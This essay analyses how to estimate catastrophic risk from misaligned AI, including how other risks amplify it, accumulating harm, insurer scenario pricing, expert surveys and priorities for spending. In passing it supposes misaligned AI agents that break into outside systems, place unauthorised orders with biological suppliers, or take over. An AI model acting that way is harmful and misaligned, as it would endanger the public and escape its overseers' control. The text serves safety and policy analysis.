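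Bales mentions in a footnote that a society weakened in this way would also be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. In that case AI makes other disasters worse, the reverse of amplification as defined for misaligned AI. If a pandemic also makes AI failures deadlier, the two effects form a loop, and an analyst who estimates them separately and adds them will miss the harm from later rounds of the loop.

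### Harm that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Much of the earlier damage comes from people misusing AI, so the scenario is not mainly about misalignment. But a misaligned agent could cause some of the disruptions or the final attack.

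When damage accumulates, we can no longer assume that each incident's severity is independent of what came before. Whether the damage leads to collapse depends on how fast society recovers. Suppose that one incident a year does one unit of lasting damage. If society repairs 50% of the damage a year, the total levels off at an average of 2 units. If it repairs 10% a year, the total rises towards 10 units and passes 5 after about seven years. If collapse begins at 5 units, the society that recovers faster will usually survive incidents that would ruin the slower one.

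In reply to the objection that past civilisations recovered from collapse, Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is much more interconnected, and she points to the rapid global effects of Covid. The pandemic did show how quickly disruption can spread, but it also weakens her case because economies and governments around the world survived it. She answers the objection that accumulation is too complex to predict by saying that the complexity makes the account more realistic. But a realistic account can still be impossible to test, and she acknowledges that researchers have yet to build models of these feedbacks and validate them against historical data and experiments. Measuring a repair rate would be a good first step.

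## Finding numbers, testing the model and using it

No recorded misalignment incident has ended in an epidemic or a nuclear war, so the worked example had to use invented pathway probabilities. An analyst can replace some of them with estimates from people whose reasoning others can check, then vary the rest to see which ones would change a decision.

### Storytellers and underwriters

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. An American terrorism insurance programme asked them what they would lose if a radioactive car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and supplied the date, the hour and the wind direction. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar exercise for advanced AI, in which the underwriters also estimate how likely each event is. It has six steps:

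1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a public body, writes a detailed story of one disaster.
2. A separate community of underwriters estimates the chance of that disaster over a stated period and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real disasters and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and real events.
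5. It publishes the story and the revised total.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats for as long as better estimates and ideas for safeguards are worth the cost.

The purpose is to find possible disasters that have never happened, because an analyst who works only from past events tends to treat the worst disaster on record as the worst possible.

In the model behind this procedure, each category of risk, such as biological disasters or grid failures, causes losses in two ways. Small losses and gains accumulate all the time, and occasionally a catastrophe causes a sudden large loss, or jump. The underwriters estimate only the jumps. If jumps in category *k* arrive at a rate of λₖ a year and cost ξₖ each on average, the expected yearly loss is

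λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

The jumps form a compound Poisson process, like the misalignment baseline. Each ξₖ must be finite, so a power law with α = 1 again needs a cap.

Suppose underwriters estimate that a biological disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill five million people, and that a grid failure has a 1 in 100 chance and would kill 2,000. The expected losses are 500 and 20 deaths a year, a total of 520. An analyst who wrote no stories, and thought of only a fifth of this risk unprompted, would expect 104 deaths a year, 416 fewer than the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues call such a shortfall a bias, but they measure it against the underwriters' estimates and assume that the errors in those estimates average out to zero. If the true chance of the biological disaster is 1 in a million, the total expected loss is 25 deaths a year, and the analyst's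 estimate is closer to the truth than the underwriters'.

The two groups work separately because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is badly placed to judge how likely it is. Underwriters who did not help write the story can decide that it is frightening but very improbable. If they are as frightened as the writers, a single inflated estimate could push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban an AI system. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the inflated one.

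The detail in the stories makes them hard to price, because a specific event is much less likely than the class of events it represents. A bomb at one street corner at eleven o'clock on one Tuesday is far less likely than a bomb somewhere in some city. If a story stands for 1,000 variants with a chance of 1 in 10 million each, the whole class has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. The agency therefore has to tell the underwriters which class of events to price. Otherwise they may price a single variant, or the total may grow just because the agency has written the same story several times.

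Adding up the categories also leaves out their effects on one another, which accounted for 1.5 of the 6.5 disasters per 100,000 years in the worked example. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real disasters can cascade from one sector to another, or cluster after someone discovers a new weakness. They think the model could allow for this but have not built that version. They also warn that a misaligned AI might favour harmful actions humans have not yet imagined, so they suggest keeping some of the stories secret.

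To estimate amplification, the agency could ask the underwriters to estimate the probability of the same story twice, changing only the auxiliary risk. In one version, the biological suppliers check every customer in person, and in the other they accept orders online. If the estimates are 2 in 100,000 and 8 in 100,000, the amplification is 4. It is still 4 if the underwriters were too pessimistic and doubled both estimates, but it would be wrong if they overestimated one version by a larger factor than the other.

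### Experts, precedents and combined scenarios

Analysts have also tried surveys, historical comparisons and projections. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff) collected past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (Undheim and a co-author) projected 19 indicators, such as economic output and trade, to 2075 under several combinations of disasters.

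| Study | Question | Answer | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | How much harm might each of 24 AI risks cause by 2030? | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks, without new safeguards | Ranking experts' concerns |
| Freitas-Groff | How often did comparable events cause extinction or a takeover of resources? | A chance of human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 | Finding the comparison on which a high or low estimate depends |
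| Undheim | How many disasters at once would put humanity on a path to extinction? | Two or more, three to five, or five to seven, depending on the assumptions | Exploring what an assumed interaction implies |

None of these studies measures how much another technology worsens the harm from misaligned AI, so an analyst can't get a value for amplification from any of them.

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. On average, they gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 9% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or damage to society on a similar scale. The 17% therefore includes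 catastrophes that kill nobody, which could include a computer outage with losses above $100 billion.

The survey also gives no total for all the risks combined. If 18 risks each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 85%. If all 18 catastrophes would happen together or not at all, the chance is 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which case is closer to the truth, and their categories overlap. A biological weapon made with AI's help could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", both among the risks experts rated most severe.

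The experts rated only risks in their own fields, which they may worry about more than others do. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these cover only disasters that kill at least 800 million people. If α is 1, raising the threshold from one million deaths to 800 million lowers a 10% chance to about 0.013%. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from different definitions of a catastrophe.

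Freitas-Groff's range is wide because different comparisons give very different answers. Asteroids, supernovas and other proposed causes of human extinction have an average chance of about 0.005% over fifty years. A comparison with species that died out after a much more intelligent one arrived, as many large animals did after humans came, gives 6.7%. A comparison with inventions that once seemed threatening gives 3.9%, although none of them caused human extinction. That last figure depends heavily on a statistical rule for events that have never happened. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the rule gives a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1) that the next one causes it, which is 4.5% if the analyst counts ten such inventions and 0.6% if they count eighty.

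Critics call arguments of this kind "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person has to accept to reach a high or low number. For amplification, it would be useful to compare similar shocks to stronger and weaker systems, such as the same computer failure at hospitals with and without a nearby hospital that can take their patients.

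In Undheim's model, the economy recovers by 2075 after most single disasters but not in the combined scenarios, one of which pairs runaway AI with leaks from synthetic biology laboratories. The lack of recovery follows mainly from the model's settings. The combined scenarios assume negative growth and very little rebound, and the one in which every disaster happens also multiplies the decline by 1.1 to 1.3. These settings were not derived from data on how such disasters interact.

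The number of disasters needed for collapse varies so much because it depends on how much extra damage disasters do in combination. If collapse begins at 6 units of damage and each disaster does 1 unit, it takes six disasters. If every pair of disasters does an extra half unit, it takes four, and if every pair does an extra 4 units, it takes two. The model tracks economic decline, not deaths, and even its worst scenario stops short of extinction.

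### How uncertainty compounds

Three moderately uncertain inputs can have a very uncertain product. Suppose that the true values of λ, *q* and *s* are each equally likely to be a third of the analyst's estimate or three times it, independently of one another. The true product is then one of four multiples of the estimated product:

| Multiple of the estimate | Chance |
|---|---|
| 27 | 1 in 8 |
| 3 | 3 in 8 |
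| 1/3 | 3 in 8 |
| 1/27 | 1 in 8 |

The geometric mean of these multiples is 1, so by that measure the estimate looks right. The arithmetic mean is (5/3)³, or 4.6, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the one case in eight where all three inputs were too low. If one over-optimistic or over-pessimistic expert supplied all three inputs, the errors may all go the same way. If they do, the multiple is either 27 or 1/27, and the arithmetic mean is 13.5.

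The right summary depends on the decision:

| Decision | Summary |
|---|---|
| How much to spend on preventing harm | Arithmetic mean |
| What people will probably see | Median |
| How to pool several forecasts of the same event | Often the geometric mean of the odds |
| How much emergency capacity to keep | A high percentile, such as the 95th |
| Whether to investigate before acting | The whole distribution |

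The arithmetic mean is the right one for spending decisions because it gives the expected number of disasters. If *q* is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, we would expect 10,000 incidents to lead to either 1 release or 100, an average of 50.5. If we used the geometric mean of *q*, which is 1 in 1,000, we would expect only 10. The choice of mean can matter as much as the data. In Freitas-Groff's comparison with intelligent species, the arithmetic mean is 6.7% and the geometric mean is 0.5%.

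When several people estimate the chance of the same event, one way to pool their forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This keeps one extreme forecaster from dominating the result. It is a reasonable default but not a settled rule, because the extreme forecaster may be right.

An average also can't show the value of learning more. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and is equally likely to prevent $1 million or $100 million of damage. Buying it has an expected gain of $40.5 million. A test that revealed the true figure would let the buyer skip the purchase if the safeguard would prevent only $1 million of damage. That would raise the expected gain to $45 million, so the test is worth up to $4.5 million.

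Amplification is a ratio, so averaging it across scenarios can mislead. Suppose an auxiliary risk raises the disaster rate either from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 200, with equal probability. The amplifications are 10 and 2, which average 6, but the expected rate rises only from 50.5 to 105, a factor of 2.1. An analyst who wants the change in expected disasters should average the rates first and then divide.

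Applying this to the biological route gives a much smaller effect than using the highest value for every input. At the top of the ranges for *q* and *s*, a fivefold increase in access gave an amplification of 3.4. If every value in those ranges is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the biological route adds an average of 0.05 disasters per 100,000 years before access widens and 0.26 afterwards. Direct harm adds 1 both before and after, so the amplification is about 1.2.

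### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start with units and time periods, where mistakes are easy to find. For example, it would be a mistake to add the Delphi study's 17% for misaligned AI to the forecasters' 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic and report a total risk of 17.3%, because the 17% covers five years and includes purely financial disasters, while the 0.3% covers one year and requires 100,000 deaths. Converting the epidemic figure to five years gives about 1.5%, but the total would still mix two kinds of harm and might count some epidemics twice.

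The analyst needs to explain what causes each interaction in the model. Multiplying epidemic deaths by 1.3 "because outages make epidemics worse" is not enough. An adequate explanation would be that an outage delays the response by ten days and cases double every five days, so the outbreak becomes four times as large. A reviewer can then look for evidence about the delay and the doubling time.

Changing the tail exponent, α, can reverse the ranking of two risk factors. Suppose a shared supplier makes every incident ten times as deadly, while rushed deployment makes incidents five times as frequent. If α is 1, the supplier multiplies the rate of million-death incidents by 10 and rushed deployment multiplies it by 5, so the supplier ranks as the bigger problem. If α is 0.5, the supplier multiplies the rate by only 3.2, and rushed deployment ranks higher. An analyst who doesn't know α should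 report both results rather than choose one.

The reviewer should also remove each input in turn and check whether the conclusion changes. Suppose five experts estimate the biological route at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 44 disasters per 100,000 years, and all five put the nuclear route at 5. The biological average is 10, so the biological route ranks first. Without the estimate of 44, the average is 1.5 and the nuclear route ranks first. The expert who said 44 may have noticed something the others missed, so the analyst shouldn't simply discard the estimate. But readers need to know that the ranking depends on one expert's estimate, and someone should ask that expert to explain it.

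Finally, the model should predict something observable within a few years. If growing dependence on shared systems raises severity by 10% a year while incidents arrive at a constant rate, harm per incident should double in about seven years. A model that predicts only a change in million-death disasters fails this test, because they are too rare for anyone to check the prediction within a lifetime. Pathogens may leave ordinary incidents unchanged, so the prediction for them could concern earlier stages, such as how often suppliers accept unauthorised orders from AI agents.

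The prediction about severity is hard to test because greater severity also pushes small incidents over the ten-death minimum. If those incidents follow the same power law, the distribution of recorded death tolls doesn't change. Analysts can avoid this problem by defining incidents without reference to harm, for example by counting every time an agent breaks into an outside system. If α is 1, about 16 such incidents before the change and 16 after it would give an even chance of detecting a doubling of severity.

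### Choosing what to reduce

Cutting the number of incidents, λ, by 10% lowers the exceedance rate by 10% for disasters of every size, whatever the tail. Cutting every death toll by 10% lowers the exceedance rate by 1 − 0.9^α, which is 15% for an α of 1.5, 10% for 1 and 5% for 0.5. With a heavier tail (a smaller α), more of the disasters above a million deaths are so far above it that they stay above it even with a tenth fewer deaths. The exceedance rate doesn't count the people saved in those disasters. An official who cares about total deaths should value the two cuts equally.

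If the government halves either λ or *s*, it removes half of the risk. Halving the other as well leaves a quarter of the original risk. The second step therefore removes only a quarter, so success with one measure makes the other less valuable.

In the worked example, halving λ prevents 3.25 disasters per 100,000 years, while halving *s* for the biological route prevents 1.5. If only harm from AI counted, a government should be willing to pay about twice as much to halve λ as to halve *s* for that route.

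But better surveillance and vaccines also help in epidemics that have nothing to do with AI. If α is 1, the forecasters' 0.3% a year implies about 30 human-caused epidemics per 100,000 years that kill more than a million people. Halving that number prevents 15 more disasters and brings biosecurity's total to 16.5, five times as many as halving λ prevents. With these inputs, halving λ would prevent more disasters than better biosecurity would only if there were more than about nine misalignment incidents a year.

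Nuclear measures have the same advantage, because a hotline or more time to decide can stop a war that starts with a faulty sensor or a political crisis. Undheim and his co-author also favour measures that work against several risks at once. A government can justify many of these measures without estimating how they affect misaligned AI.

There is still a serious case for spending on alignment first. Preventing misalignment incidents reduces harm by every route, including ones nobody has imagined, whereas a vaccine helps only against a disease. The argument is strongest for very capable AI. In the earlier example of such a system, removing the auxiliary technology lowered the chance of disaster per incident from 60% to 50%, while halving the number of incidents would halve the number of disasters.

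Saeri and colleagues also argue that a safeguard built into an AI model could reduce many risks at once, because the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. They add that only a few developers would have to act. But the experts they surveyed judged only the dangers, so the survey provides no evidence about which safeguards work or what they cost.

The main weakness in the case for putting alignment first is that nobody has measured how much the incident rate, λ, falls for each million dollars spent on alignment. Companies may also use AI systems more as they become safer. If the chance of an incident per use halves while use triples, λ rises by 50%.

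The agency could compare the options using Carpenter and colleagues' procedure, in which each story should include a point where a different decision would have prevented or reduced the loss. It could give the underwriters three versions of one story: one with no new spending, one in which a developer has spent $100 million on alignment, and one in which a government has spent the same amount on disease surveillance. The underwriters would then have to estimate how much each $100 million reduces the loss.
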